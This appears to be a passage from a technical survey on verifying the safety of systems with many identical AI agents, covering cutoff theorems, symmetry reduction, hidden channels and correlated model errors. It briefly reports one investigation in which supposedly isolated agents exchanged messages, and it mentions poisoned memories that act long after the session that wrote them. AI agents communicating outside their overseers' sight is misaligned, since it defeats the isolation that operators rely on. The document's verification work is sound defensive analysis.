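| Several, with zero tests | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Several, without zero tests | P-complete | Polynomial time |
| One, with zero tests | NL-complete | Polynomial time |
| One, without zero tests | NL-complete | NL-complete |

P-complete problems are the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. NL-complete problems are also solvable in polynomial time, and a non-deterministic algorithm can solve them with very little memory.

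Without zero tests, raising a counter never blocks a step. Roupin's procedure looks for a counter that an agent can raise without first lowering another. Extra agents can do the same, so the counter can reach any value, and the procedure treats it as unlimited from then on. It repeats the search until the error state is reachable or no further counter qualifies, which takes at most one repetition per counter.

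The cutoff can still be very large. For example, a system might have ten levels of approval, with a counter for the unused approvals at each level. An agent may issue one approval at level 1, or use up two approvals at one level to issue one at the next, and then stops. An agent that finds an approval at level 10 may use it to deploy a change. A level-10 approval takes 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 agents, so a deployment takes 1,024. The procedure reaches the verdict after ten repetitions, whereas exhaustive checks would not find a deployment until they reached 1,024 agents.

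The cutoff is small when agents share a single counter that they can test for zero. Suppose one agent cannot reach the error state alone but a larger group can. Roupin lets the first agent follow a path to the error state while helpers cancel its changes to the counter. A helper subtracts one after the first agent adds one, and adds one before the first agent subtracts one, so the counter is at 0 whenever the first agent needs to test it. Each step needs at most one new helper, so a path of m steps needs at most m + 1 agents. The path need not visit any local state twice, so it has at most |Q| − 1 steps, and |Q| agents are always enough.

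A cutoff would not help with several counters that have zero tests. A single agent with two such counters can carry out any computation, so the check at one fixed size might never finish. The problem is also undecidable when the invariant must hold for every number of agents, though this is less obvious because other agents can interfere with the one that computes. In Roupin's proof, all participating agents carry out every operation together. With n of them, each counter holds n times the value it would hold with one agent, so a counter that should be zero is still zero.

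All of these results require the counters to start at 0. Suppose agents must subtract one from a counter before they pay a refund. If the counter starts at 1, only one agent can ever do this, so the ticket is safe for every n. If it starts at 0, some agent must first add one, but any number of identical agents can do that, and just as many can then pay. Letting "whichever agent gets there first" create the ticket in a separate, unguarded step therefore makes a double refund possible again.

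Roupin points out that a counter starting at 1 also raises the complexity. Only the first agent to subtract from it can pass, so the others cannot imitate that agent. It can then behave like a single machine with its own counters. Deciding whether such a machine can reach a given state is EXPSPACE-complete when it has several counters and no zero tests. Programmers call such counters semaphores, and a semaphore that starts at 1 is a lock, so this result agrees with the higher complexity of atomic claims.

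### Steps that move every agent

In a broadcast, one agent sends a signal and all the others react in the same step, each according to its local state. An instruction to drop all current tasks is a broadcast only if every agent obeys it before anything else happens. If the agents read it from a shared file at different times, the results for registers apply instead.

An added agent that copies another cannot repeat its broadcast without making every agent react a second time, and it cannot stay idle because it has to react along with the rest. A violation still carries over to larger systems. Jaber and colleagues show that if one state of the system has at least as many agents in every local state as another, then any broadcast possible in the smaller is possible in the larger, and the larger still has at least as many agents in every local state afterwards. They use this to prove that safety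 is decidable as long as the steps have no guards.

Some templates with broadcasts require checking far more agents than the 16 in Jaber and colleagues' example. No primitive recursive function of the template's size bounds the cutoff for templates with broadcasts, or the time needed to check them. Primitive recursive functions are those a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before each loop begins. They include exponentials and towers of exponentials whose height grows with the input.

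The cutoff is small again if agents can reach the forbidden state without depending on a partner. Jaber and colleagues call a step free if it is internal, sends a broadcast, or receives a broadcast whose sender makes the same move. If every path to a forbidden state consists of free steps, and the guards meet the required conditions, then the cutoff equals the number of agents in the forbidden situation, because the proof can remove all the others. The 16-agent template does not meet this condition, because an agent enters the error state only when it receives a broadcast from an agent in a different local state. No general method can decide safety for systems that freely combine broadcasts with guards that concern all agents.

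### Unlimited text and names

The registers so far hold one of finitely many values, but a memory record for AI agents holds text. If the record has no length limit, a single agent with a finite program can use it as the tape of a Turing machine. Safety is then undecidable even for n = 1, so a cutoff on the number of agents does not help. A verifier has to reduce the text to finitely many cases, such as "free" and "taken", and show that the discarded details do not affect the invariant.

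Agents can also write their names in a text record. A copycat with its own name would write something different from the agent it follows, so the argument against "at most one agent acts" no longer applies. Protocols with names can still fail, though. Suppose an agent that reads "free" writes its name, reads the record again, and pays if it finds its own name there. If two agents both read "free" before either writes, agent 1 can complete the remaining steps and pay, and then agent 2 can do the same. Classical mutual-exclusion algorithms that use only reads and writes avoid this by giving each process its own record to write in. The number of records then grows with n, so the results for a fixed set of registers don't cover these algorithms.

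Esparza and colleagues also conclude that nameless agents cannot implement consensus or time-stamps with a fixed number of small registers, which had been an open question. Earlier work had used registers of unlimited size or, like Aspnes's algorithm, an unlimited number of small ones. If a fixed number of small registers were enough, the safety problem for such registers would be undecidable, but Esparza and colleagues prove that it is decidable.

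### What agent runtimes offer

A runtime is the software that runs the agents and carries out their tool calls. It usually gives an agent one tool to read shared state and another to write it. Between the two calls, the language model generates the agent's next action, which takes seconds or minutes, according to Yang and colleagues. Unless the runtime adds some protection, these separate reads and writes are register access, and the copycat argument rules out "at most one" invariants for agents with the same template and no names.

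One remedy is a lock that the agent holds from its read to its write. All other agents must then wait while its model runs. If each of 3,000 agents holds the lock for one minute, the last one gets it after about 50 hours. An agent may also crash while it holds the lock. Esparza and colleagues give this as a reason designers of sensor networks don't use locks.

The other common remedy lets agents work without a lock. When an agent tries to write, the runtime checks whether the record has changed since the agent read it. If it has, the agent discards its work and starts again. The check and the write form one atomic operation, so only one agent can take the ticket. Each restart repeats the agent's inference. If 100 agents each have to update the same record, all start together, and one succeeds in each round, they make 5,050 attempts and waste 4,950 of them.

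The lock or the check has to cover everything the agent based its decision on. Locking only the objects that agents write to would not have prevented the failure that Lyu and colleagues recorded on a live cluster.

Retrying also works only if the runtime can discard an agent's work. A database can hold back a transaction's changes until it has checked them, but a tool call that pays a customer takes effect at once. If an agent pays first and then fails the check, the runtime can't undo the payment, so the agent has to claim the ticket before it pays. That order prevents a second refund, but if the agent crashes after claiming the ticket and before paying, the customer gets no refund.

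The table below covers invariants of the form "no agent reaches the error state". The agents are finite-state and identical unless the row mentions a leader.

| Access to shared state | Cutoff | Safety problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One register | At most 2\|Q\| + 1 | Polynomial time |
| Several registers whose initial values no agent can write again | At most 2\|Q\| + 1 | coNP-complete |
| One register, with a leader | Polynomial in the two templates | coNP-complete |
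| Fresh registers in every round | Can be exponential | PSPACE-complete |
| Atomic claims and locks | Can be exponential | At least PSPACE-hard; within EXPSPACE for one record |
| One counter that starts at 0, with zero tests | At most \|Q\| | NL-complete |
| Several counters that start at 0, without zero tests | Can be exponential | P-complete |
| The same, but one counter starts at 1 | Can be exponential | EXPSPACE-hard |
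| Several counters, with zero tests | No help: one agent is already undecidable | Undecidable |
| Broadcasts without guards | No primitive recursive bound | Decidable, but no primitive recursive time bound |
| Text of unlimited length | No help: one agent is already undecidable | Undecidable |

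## Symmetry: when agents are interchangeable

The copycat argument works because the copycat has the same template as the agent it follows. Symmetry generalizes this assumption. It means that exchanging two agents turns every possible run into another possible run. Symmetry can greatly reduce the computation needed to check a system with a given number of agents, but it does not determine how many agents to check.

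The exact definition uses a permutation π, a rule that reassigns the agents' numbers. Applied to a state (q1, …, qn; d), it moves the local states to their new places and leaves the record d alone. If d contains an agent's number, as in "taken by agent 2", π changes that number to match. The survey *Replication and Abstraction* (2010) requires three things to survive the exchange:

- **Steps.** If the system can step from state s to state t, it can also step from π(s) to π(t).
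- **Initial states.** If a run can begin in s, a run can also begin in π(s).
- **The property.** It has the same verdict in s and in π(s).

A system that meets these conditions for every permutation is fully symmetric. The ticket meets them, since its invariant, "at most one agent is in *acting*", mentions no particular agent. The invariant "agent 7 never pays" would fail the third condition. A team in which agent 1 always starts in *cleared* and the others in *ready* would fail the second.

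Symmetry requires agents to have identical templates, but they can be in different local states. For example, just before the second refund, agent 1 has paid and agent 2 is about to. The system is still symmetric because the mirror-image run, in which agent 2 pays first, is also possible. Symmetry concerns only which steps are possible, and a template can allow several steps from one local state, so a language model can answer the same text differently each time without breaking symmetry.

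### Counting agents instead of naming them

If it makes no difference which agent is which, a model checker can forget their numbers and record only how many agents are in each local state. This is counter abstraction. A step from q to q′ lowers the count for q by one and raises the count for q′ by one, as *Verification of an industrial asynchronous leader election algorithm* (2018) describes. The double refund then looks like this:

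| Step | ready | cleared | acting | stopped | Record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | free |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | free |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | free |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | taken |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | taken |

The invariant is now that the count for *acting* never exceeds 1. The 11 states that two agents can reach shrink to 7 descriptions.

The saving grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with 10 local states each and a record with 5 values gave 50 billion combinations. We can count the descriptions by drawing the ten agents as dots in a row and inserting nine bars to divide them into ten groups, one for each local state. Two bars side by side mean that no agent is in the corresponding local state. Each description corresponds to exactly one way of choosing which 9 of the 19 places hold bars, and there are 19!/(9! × 10!) = 92,378 ways. Each description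 can occur with any of the 5 record values, so the total is 461,890.

According to *Replication and Abstraction*, the reduced system satisfies exactly the same symmetric properties as the original. But for 3,000 agents with the same template, about 2.8 × 10^26 descriptions remain. For a tool that can handle 10^15 states, counting raises the limit from about fourteen agents to about 150.

A checker that keeps only counts cannot follow one agent through a run, as it must to check a property such as "no agent edits again after losing its access." By symmetry, if agent 1 can never violate the property, neither can any other agent, so the checker can keep agent 1's local state and count how many of the others are in each state. For ten agents, this takes 10 × 48,620 × 5 = 2,431,000 descriptions. Jacobs and colleagues use the same argument for properties about any h agents, checking them only for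 the first h.

### Counting for every size at once

In *Reasoning about Systems with Many Processes*, German and Sistla used counts to verify systems of every size with one computation. Their systems consist of a control process and n identical users. The control process is a leader, so they track its state separately and count the users in each local state.

The result is a vector addition system with states, a finite graph in which each edge adds fixed integers to a list of counters. A path may use an edge only if no counter falls below zero. For example, when two users communicate, the edge subtracts one from the counters of their old local states and adds one to the counters of their new ones.

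To cover every n, the graph begins with a loop that adds one user in an initial state on each pass. A path can repeat the loop any number of times before the run begins, so this one graph contains every run of every system in the family.

The counters have no upper limit, so a search through all their values would never end. German and Sistla prove that if a violation exists, one also exists on a path whose length is at most double exponential in the size of the templates (the exponent itself grows exponentially), so the search can stop at that length. The same bound gives a cutoff, so it is enough to check every system with up to a double exponential number of users, although that is too many to check in practice. Without the control process, verification takes only time polynomial in the size of the template.

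Counting the agents in each local state only up to a small limit takes less computation. *Counter Attack on Byzantine Generals* (2012) builds on an earlier abstraction by Pnueli, Xu and Zuck that distinguishes only 0, 1 and more than 1. With 10 local states and 5 record values, 3^10 × 5 = 295,245 descriptions cover systems of every size.

But the smaller description can include runs that no real system has. Kouvaros gives an example with ten agents in which one step reduces the number of agents in one local state from five to three and raises the number in another from four to six. If the counters stop at "two or more", both stay the same, so the abstract system can repeat the step forever. In a real system, the first local state would run out of agents. If the abstract system never violates the invariant, no real system does either, but a violation in the abstract system may not occur in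 any real one.

### Why symmetry alone gives no cutoff

Even when agents are identical, verifying the invariant for three does not guarantee it for three thousand. The memory with eight slots is fully symmetric, but it loses the safety notice only when there are at least eight agents. With seven agents, counting reduces 128 reachable states to 8, all of them safe. With eight agents, it reduces 256 to 9, one of which violates the invariant.

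In general, symmetry makes each instance of a family smaller but doesn't limit the number of instances. Proving a cutoff also requires a fact about how the agents interact. The copycat argument, for example, relies on the fact that repeating a read or a write doesn't change the record, which isn't true of appending to a full memory. Roupin's agents with several shared counters and zero tests are also fully symmetric, but no algorithm can decide safety for all such systems.

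### Roles and leaders

Many teams have several kinds of agent, such as coders and reviewers. Swapping two coders in a possible run always gives another possible run, but swapping a coder with a reviewer may not. Each role therefore gets its own template and its own set of counts. German and Sistla allow any fixed number of roles, and Kouvaros describes the size of the system as a list of numbers, one for each role.

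Each extra role weakens the reduction. Five coders and five reviewers, with 10 local states each, have 2,002 descriptions per role. With the 5 record values, that gives 2,002 × 2,002 × 5, or about 20 million, compared with 461,890 for ten identical agents. If all ten agents have different templates, the number returns to 50 billion. The dissertation *Exploiting replication in automated program verification* accordingly offers exhaustive verification of large systems provided their components fall into a few types.

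A leader is a role with exactly one member. Its local state has to stay separate from the counts. Adding a leader can make the safety problem harder, as it does for agents that share a register.

A team may also choose its leader during the run, for instance by making the first agent to claim a lock the orchestrator. This does not break symmetry, since any agent could have claimed the lock first. "Orchestrator" is then a local state that an agent enters, so the team needs only one template.

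### Names and priorities

Agents with names are still interchangeable if they only test whether two names are equal, but not if a rule puts the names in order. Suppose three agents pass a token from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. Exchanging agents 1 and 2 turns "agent 1 passes the token to agent 2" into "agent 2 passes the token to agent 1", which the rule forbids. Only rotations of the whole circle preserve the rule. A circle of n agents has only n rotations, so they can reduce the number of states by at most a factor of n.

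Counter abstraction can still be exact under some priority rules. Suppose a waiting agent may start editing if nobody else is editing and no agent with a lower number is waiting. The agents are not interchangeable, because agent 1 goes before agent 2 when both are waiting. But whenever at least one agent is waiting and nobody is editing, exactly one waiting agent can start, and the counts change in the same way whichever agent it is. Counter abstraction is therefore still exact for an invariant such as "at most one agent edits". Emerson and colleagues named a class of such nearly symmetric systems "virtually symmetric", and *Identification and Counter Abstraction for Full Virtual Symmetry* presents an efficient procedure for identifying them.

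This no longer works if the lower number wins between agents in different local states, for example one waiting to read and one waiting to delete. The counts show one agent in each local state, but not which of them has the lower number. The model can instead let either agent win. It then includes every real run and some impossible ones, so a proof of safety also holds for the real system, but a violation has to be checked against the actual priorities. If there are only a few priority levels, the model can instead treat each level as a role.

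### Neighbours in a fixed network

In some systems, agents share state only with their neighbours. In a ring, for example, each agent might share one file with the agent on its left and another with the agent on its right. Exchanging two distant agents would give them the wrong neighbours, so the ring's only symmetries are again its rotations.

Namjoshi and Trefler (2019), in *Symmetry Reduction for the Local Mu-Calculus*, compare neighbourhoods instead of whole systems. Two agents are "balanced" if their connections match and their corresponding neighbours are also balanced. The second condition is necessary because an agent's neighbours can change the state it shares with them, and their behaviour depends on their own neighbours. The checker computes which local states one agent can reach, including through its neighbours' changes to shared state. The result applies to every agent balanced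 with that agent.

All agents in a ring of identical agents are balanced, so one representative is enough for a ring of any size. A ring that alternates between two templates has two representatives for any even number of agents.

This covers every size, which global symmetry does not, but the property has to concern a single agent and the state it shares with its neighbours. The calculation also allows neighbours to be in any local states that fit what they share, even if that combination never occurs in a real run, so it can raise false alarms. Namjoshi and Trefler show that it is exact if the interactions are "outward-facing", which roughly means that what a neighbour can do to the shared state does not depend on its internal state.

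Networks are often irregular, and an agent with two neighbours cannot be balanced with one that has five. Namjoshi (2013), in *Model Checking in Bits and Pieces*, handles this in a version of the dining philosophers, a standard exercise in which neighbours share forks and a philosopher may eat only while holding all the adjacent ones. He replaces the list of forks with a single fact, whether the philosopher holds all of them. This leaves only two kinds of philosopher in any network, those with neighbours and those without. The calculation shows that a philosopher who is eating holds all the adjacent forks. Two neighbours cannot both hold the fork between them, so they never eat at the same time, whatever the shape or size of the network.

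Local symmetry is less useful when all agents share the same memory, because every agent is a neighbour of every other. For a single lock shared by all agents, Namjoshi could prove mutual exclusion with this kind of reasoning only after adding a variable that records which agent entered last.

### Private memory

Agents that start out identical become different as they work. One may have read the customer's file, while another has failed the same test twice. This does not break symmetry if the model includes each agent's private memory in its local state and agents with the same memory can take the same steps.

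The drawback is a larger number of local states. If each of ten agents also stores three yes-or-no facts, its 10 local states become 80, and the number of descriptions rises from 461,890 to about 25 trillion.

If the memory can grow without limit, the number of counters becomes infinite. *Parameterized Verification of Asynchronous Round-Based Distributed Algorithms via Reduction to Finite-Counter Systems* (2026) addresses this problem for agents that work in rounds, where every new round adds counters. A finite set of counters would be enough if all agents stayed within a fixed number of rounds of each other, but a fast agent can get arbitrarily far ahead of a slow one. An AI agent that keeps adding to its notes also adds counters, because every new version of the notes is a new local state. As with shared text records, the verifier has to reduce the notes to finitely many cases.

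Symmetry is harder to use when agents' memories contain other agents' names. Suppose agent 1's notes contain "agent 2 is reviewing my change". After agents 1 and 2 swap places, agent 2's notes must contain "agent 1 is reviewing my change". *Replication and Abstraction* shows that symmetry can still hold if the permutation also renames agents inside private memory. But the number of possible notes now grows with n, so a fixed set of counters is no longer enough. Recognising that two states are the same up to renaming also becomes hard, because sorting the agents by local state can change the names that other agents have stored.

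### Agents that share a model but differ otherwise

Two agents are symmetric when they could take the same steps from the same local state. Running the same language model does not guarantee this, because the agents may have different prompts or permissions, and a runtime may use two versions of the model side by side.

Any difference between agents that has finitely many possible values can become a label in each agent's local state. One combined template then covers all the agents, and its transitions depend on the label. This works well if agents can have the labels in any proportion, or if a label can change during a run. For example, if the runtime can withdraw an agent's permission to delete files, "may delete" belongs in the local state, and withdrawing the permission is a step that changes this label.

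A label is not enough when safety depends on how many agents have it. If every agent may start with any label, the family includes teams with three orchestrators and teams with none. A proof that all these teams are safe also covers the real system, which always has exactly one. But a violation may be possible only with two orchestrators, in which case the proof fails even though the real system may be safe. The orchestrator should then have its own template, with the number of orchestrators fixed at one.

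| Difference | Where it belongs |
| --- | --- |
| Task in the prompt, from finitely many kinds | Local state |
| Permission that can change during a run | Local state |
| Fixed permission that any number of agents may have | Local state, or a template for each set of permissions |
| Fixed permission for a set number of agents, such as ten reviewers | New template with its own count |
| Model version that stays fixed during a run | New template, if the versions can take different steps |
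| Model version that can change in the middle of a task | One combined template, with the version in the local state |

Whether two model versions can take different steps depends on how much detail the template includes. A template that describes how the model responds to particular texts may have to change with every version. The template for the most general agent, which may take any action its interface permits, is the same for both versions if they have the same tools and permissions.

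Symmetry is hard to use when an orchestrator writes a unique prompt for each new agent. The number of prompts then grows with the number of agents, so no finite list of templates or labels covers systems of every size. If the prompts only assign different files to agents that otherwise follow the same rules, the verifier may be able to treat the file names as interchangeable, like agent names. But checking the first three agents does not cover a fourth if each prompt can introduce new rules.

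## Independence: what may connect agents apart from the modelled state

Two agents can be interchangeable and still influence each other through something the model leaves out, such as a log file that both can read. Proofs about many agents usually assume that the agents are "independent" in some sense, and the word has at least four meanings:

| Meaning | Two agents are independent if… | Example |
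| --- | --- | --- |
| Closure | they influence each other only through the shared state in the model | They share the ticket record and nothing else |
| Commutation | their next steps lead to the same state in either order | They edit different files |
| Non-interference | neither can falsify a condition that the other relies on | One holds a lock, and the other cannot release it |
| Statistical independence | an error by one does not change the probability of an error by the other | One misreads a file, and the other is no more likely to misread it |

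Every cutoff theorem needs closure. Some methods of proof also use commutation or non-interference. None of them needs statistical independence of errors.

### Closure

The register model has closure by definition because its agents can affect each other only through the record. Namjoshi imposes the same rule on networks, where a process may access only its internal variables and the shared variables attached to its own node.

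Cutoff proofs rely on this rule whenever they add or remove an agent. According to the copycat argument, the other agents can carry on as before when a copycat joins, because they find the same values in the record. That would be wrong if the copycat used up the last of a quota that the others need.

In *Proving Cutoff Bounds for Safety Properties in First-Order Logic*, Lotan, Frenkel and Shoham (2024) instead delete one agent at a time. One of their examples is a tree of nodes in which a node may terminate once all its children have reported that they are finished. The invariant is that if the root has terminated, so has every other node. They show that for any tree with more than two nodes, a tree with one node fewer can match every step, so checking trees of one and two nodes is enough. An automatic solver checks the match against the rules that define the possible steps. If real nodes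 could also use a channel that these rules omit to signal each other to stop waiting, the real tree might violate the invariant even though the proof is correct for the model.

A channel missing from the model may affect safety only when there are many agents. Suppose each agent asks a scanning service for approval before it publishes a change. In the model, the service answers "approved" or "rejected" and the agents share nothing, so checking one agent is enough to verify a team of any size. But the real service accepts only 100 requests a minute and returns an error to the rest, and the runtime publishes a change when it gets an error. If each agent makes one request, an unapproved change can be published only when the team has more than 100 agents. The rate limit is a counter that all the agents share, and a model that included it would have a cutoff of 101.

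### Channels that a model leaves out

Agents built on language models have many other channels of this kind. A cache may give one agent an answer computed for another. An agent that is debugging may read a log that contains another agent's output. Two agents may read and edit the same public web page. They may also share an account at an external service, where one agent's payment can leave too little money for the other's.

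*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep state between tasks. The state it covers includes memories, task ledgers, permissions, credentials, audit records, conditions that trigger an agent, and outside effects such as a partially completed purchase. A developer could check whether one agent can change each item and another can notice the change. The two agents need not run at the same time. For example, the survey describes poisoned memories that are written in an ordinary session and take effect long after it ends.

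Isolation can also fail where developers believe they have enforced it. The evaluation organisation METR investigated an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face and found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had been exchanging messages (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

One way to test closure is to fix an agent's context and the modelled shared state, vary what the other agents do, and record the agent's next step. The test needs many repetitions because a language model's answers vary even when its input doesn't. If the other agents' behaviour changes how often the agent takes each step, there is a hidden channel, but the channel is harmless to a safety invariant as long as the template already permits every step. For example, if a message in a log leads an agent to claim a ticket that it was already free to claim, no new run becomes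 possible. The proof fails only if the channel leads to a step that the template lacks or prevents a step that the proof requires.

Passing the test does not prove closure. With too few agents to reach the rate limit, the test would miss the fault in the scanning example. Like the check it is meant to support, it can miss faults that appear only with more agents. It may also miss reads that the runtime does not record, which *S-Bus* tries to measure, and any change in how agents behave in larger groups.

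### Commutation

Two steps by different agents commute if neither prevents the other and both orders end in the same state. In the ticket example with separate reads and writes, two reads commute. Reading the record and writing "taken" do not, because an agent that reads after the write stops instead of paying. Whether steps commute can depend on the current state. Two payments of 30 from a budget of 100 commute, but two payments of 60 do not, because whichever comes first prevents the other.

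Partial-order reduction uses commutation to avoid checking orders that make no difference. With two agents, the ticket has six complete runs. Four of them end in a double refund and differ only in the order of the two reads and the order of the two writes, so a checker can explore one and skip the other three. This leaves three runs to check. In two of these, one agent finishes before the other starts. Symmetry makes those two equivalent, so checking two runs in total is enough.

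If ten agents each take two steps on their own files, there are about 2.4 × 10^15 possible orders and 3^10 = 59,049 states. All the steps commute, so if the invariant concerns only the final result, the checker can follow a single order through 21 states.

Steps that commute can still be unsafe. The two writes that complete the double refund commute, and the customer gets two refunds in either order. The checker must also detect violations between the steps. Suppose one agent updates a library from version 1 to version 2, another agent does the same to a program that uses it, and the program must never be newer than the library. Both orders end with the library and the program at version 2, but if the program is updated first, the invariant fails until the library is updated. Partial-order reduction must therefore keep both orders when both steps affect the invariant.

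Commutation reduces the work of checking a system of a given size, but it does not limit which sizes must be checked. It also helps less when agents share a log, because two appends do not commute if a later reader can see which came first.

### Non-interference

A compositional proof examines one agent at a time instead of the whole system. Owicki and Gries published the classic version in 1976. Each agent i has an assertion θ_i, a condition on its own local state and the shared state. As Namjoshi sets out, the proof has to establish three facts:

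- θ_i is true at the start.
- Every step by agent i keeps θ_i true.
- Every step by another agent j keeps θ_i true, provided that θ_i and θ_j were both true before it.

All the assertions are then true in every reachable state. The condition on other agents' steps is non-interference. (In computer security, the same word means that secret data cannot affect what outsiders see.)

The ticket with atomic claims has a short proof of this kind. It adds a variable called *last*, to which an agent writes its own number when it claims the ticket. No agent reads *last*, so it cannot affect what they do. Let θ_i be:

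> If agent i is in *acting*, then the record holds "taken" and *last* is i.

At the start no agent is in *acting*, so θ_i is true. Agent i can enter *acting* only by claiming the ticket, and the same step sets the record to "taken" and *last* to i. Agent i's only other step leads to *stopped*, where θ_i is trivially true.

Now let another agent j take a step. If agent i is not in *acting*, the step leaves it where it is, and θ_i stays true. If agent i is in *acting*, then by θ_i the record holds "taken". Agent j can then only move to *stopped*, which changes neither the record nor *last*.

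If two agents were in *acting* at once, *last* would have to equal both their numbers, which is impossible. So at most one agent ever pays. This argument doesn't depend on how many agents there are, so it holds for any number of them.

The same proof attempt fails for the ticket with separate reads and writes. Suppose agent i has paid while agent j is in *cleared*. Agent j can still write "taken" and set *last* to j, as happens in the last step of the double refund, and this makes θ_i false.

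Without *last*, the assertions would be too weak to prove even the safe version safe. Each could require the record to hold "taken" while its agent is in *acting*, but two agents could be in *acting* at once and both satisfy that requirement. For Namjoshi's shared lock, the calculation without *last* produces assertions that exclude nothing. Compositional reasoning can thus fail to prove a safe system safe. One remedy is to gradually expose more of the agents' internal state to the proof. In the worst case, the proof exposes all of it, and the calculation becomes a search through the whole system again.

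When it works, the method is fast. Namjoshi reports that a calculation for 3,000 dining philosophers in a ring took about one second, whereas the model checker SPIN ran out of space at about ten philosophers. The method's running time grows roughly with the square of the number of agents.

Rely–guarantee reasoning, a closely related method, gives each agent a rely condition, which describes the changes it can tolerate from others, and a guarantee, which describes the changes it may make. For the atomic ticket, every agent relies on nobody else changing the record or *last* once the record holds "taken", and guarantees that it changes them only when the record holds "free". The guarantee implies the rely condition, so one comparison covers every pair of agents with this template.

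Parameterised compositional model checking is the problem of deciding whether a compositional proof exists for all sizes of a family. This can be much easier than deciding whether the family is safe. Deciding safety is coNP-complete for Esparza and colleagues' leader and contributors, and undecidable in general for rings of finite-state agents, but searching for a compositional proof takes polynomial time in both cases. Such a proof shows that the family is safe at every size, though a safe family may not have one, as the lock without *last* illustrates. Namjoshi also reports a theorem, proved with Trefler, that a small abstract network is enough to establish any such compositional invariant, although a person has to choose a suitable abstraction.

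### An environment that may change anything

One good answer to the worry about hidden channels is to include in the model an environment that can change the unprotected state at any moment, in any way. This environment can make any change that real logs, caches and web pages can make, so a safety proof that holds under all its changes also covers the real ones.

In the scanning example, modelling the service as able to return an error at any time would have exposed the fault, because even a single agent in the model could publish an unapproved change. The developer could then make the runtime hold back the change after an error. With that fix, the invariant holds for any number of agents, and nobody needs to know the rate limit.

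The cost is that many useful properties are no longer provable. For the ticket with atomic claims, it depends on what the environment may do to the record:

| Changes the environment may make | At most one agent pays | Some agent eventually pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Holds | Holds, if every agent keeps moving |
| From "free" to "taken" | Holds | Can fail |
| Any | Can fail | Can fail |

If the environment may write "free" after the first payment, a second agent can claim the ticket and pay again. A proof can then cover only each agent's own steps, for example that it never pays without first making a successful claim. In rely–guarantee reasoning, proving anything about the shared state requires assuming some limit on how the environment may change it.

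The middle row is often a reasonable compromise. A developer can set the database's permissions so that only the atomic claim can write to the record and no program can write "free". The proof then depends on those permissions, but the rest of the environment may still behave arbitrarily. Guarantees that work gets done are harder to recover, because a service that is allowed to return an error every time can stop every agent forever.

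An arbitrary environment can also produce false alarms, since the model includes changes that no real cache or web page would make. It also doesn't automatically cover new actions that become available to the agents. Ding and colleagues note that a cached credential can grant access long after the user meant it to lapse. If that credential lets an agent pay without claiming the ticket, the template has to include this action, even if its environment can change arbitrarily.

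### Statistical independence of errors

Two errors are statistically independent if the probability that both occur is the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 0.001 probability of violating a rule during a run. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. If the errors are perfectly correlated, either all the agents violate the rule or none does, so the chance is 0.1 per cent.

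| | Independent errors | Perfectly correlated errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one violation | 63% | 0.1% |
| All 1,000 agents violate the rule | 10^−3000 | 0.1% |
| Average number of violations per run | 1 | 1 |

An error rate of 0.001 per agent does not determine which column applies. If we assume nothing about how the errors are related, the chance of at least one violation could be anywhere from 0.1 to 100 per cent. It would be 100 per cent if exactly one agent failed in every run.

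Cutoff theorems avoid this problem because they concern which runs are possible. In Lotan and colleagues' definition, as in the register model, a step is possible or impossible and has no probability. If the template allows an agent to make a certain error, the checker checks runs in which one agent makes it and runs in which they all do, so it already covers the worst correlation. For the same reason, a violation with probability 0.001 counts as a violation at n = 1, and a cutoff theorem cannot make it acceptable.

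Correlation matters when a system's safety depends on several agents being unlikely to fail together, for example when one agent reviews another's work or a group votes.

### How strongly language models' errors correlate

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another and a fixed program scored both. When both agents used the same model, mistral-small-24b, they both failed on 90 per cent of the missions on which at least one failed. Two agents that each fail on 1 per cent of missions would both fail on 1 mission in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but on about 95 in 10,000 if their failures overlapped by 90 per cent.

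In a handoff, though, one agent's mistake may cause the other's, so shared weaknesses may not account for all of the 90 per cent. Replacing one agent's model with a different one significantly reduced the association, which is better evidence for shared weaknesses. Using a model from another vendor did not reduce it significantly further.

Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for shared companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer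 gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

Some of this correlation comes from the material the agents read. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports error correlations between 0.53 and 0.69 among three agents that judged how real events had turned out. The evidence they had retrieved was typically ambiguous, incomplete or misleading. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

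The correlation between models' errors can also be low. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) examined four pairs of models on difficult science questions. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer between 2.1 and 46.5 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. A developer who wants agents that fail separately has to measure how often the particular models fail together on tasks like the ones they will do.

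Adding agents does little when the correlation is high. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a standard formula for the number of independent voters to which N correlated ones are equivalent:

> N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two votes. With ρ = 0.5, a thousand agents are equivalent to about two independent ones, and no number of agents can be equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent agents. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model, answering 84.3 per cent of questions correctly compared with 90.5 per cent. Combining different models can still help in other cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which combining models improved reliability, but by less than half of what independence would predict.

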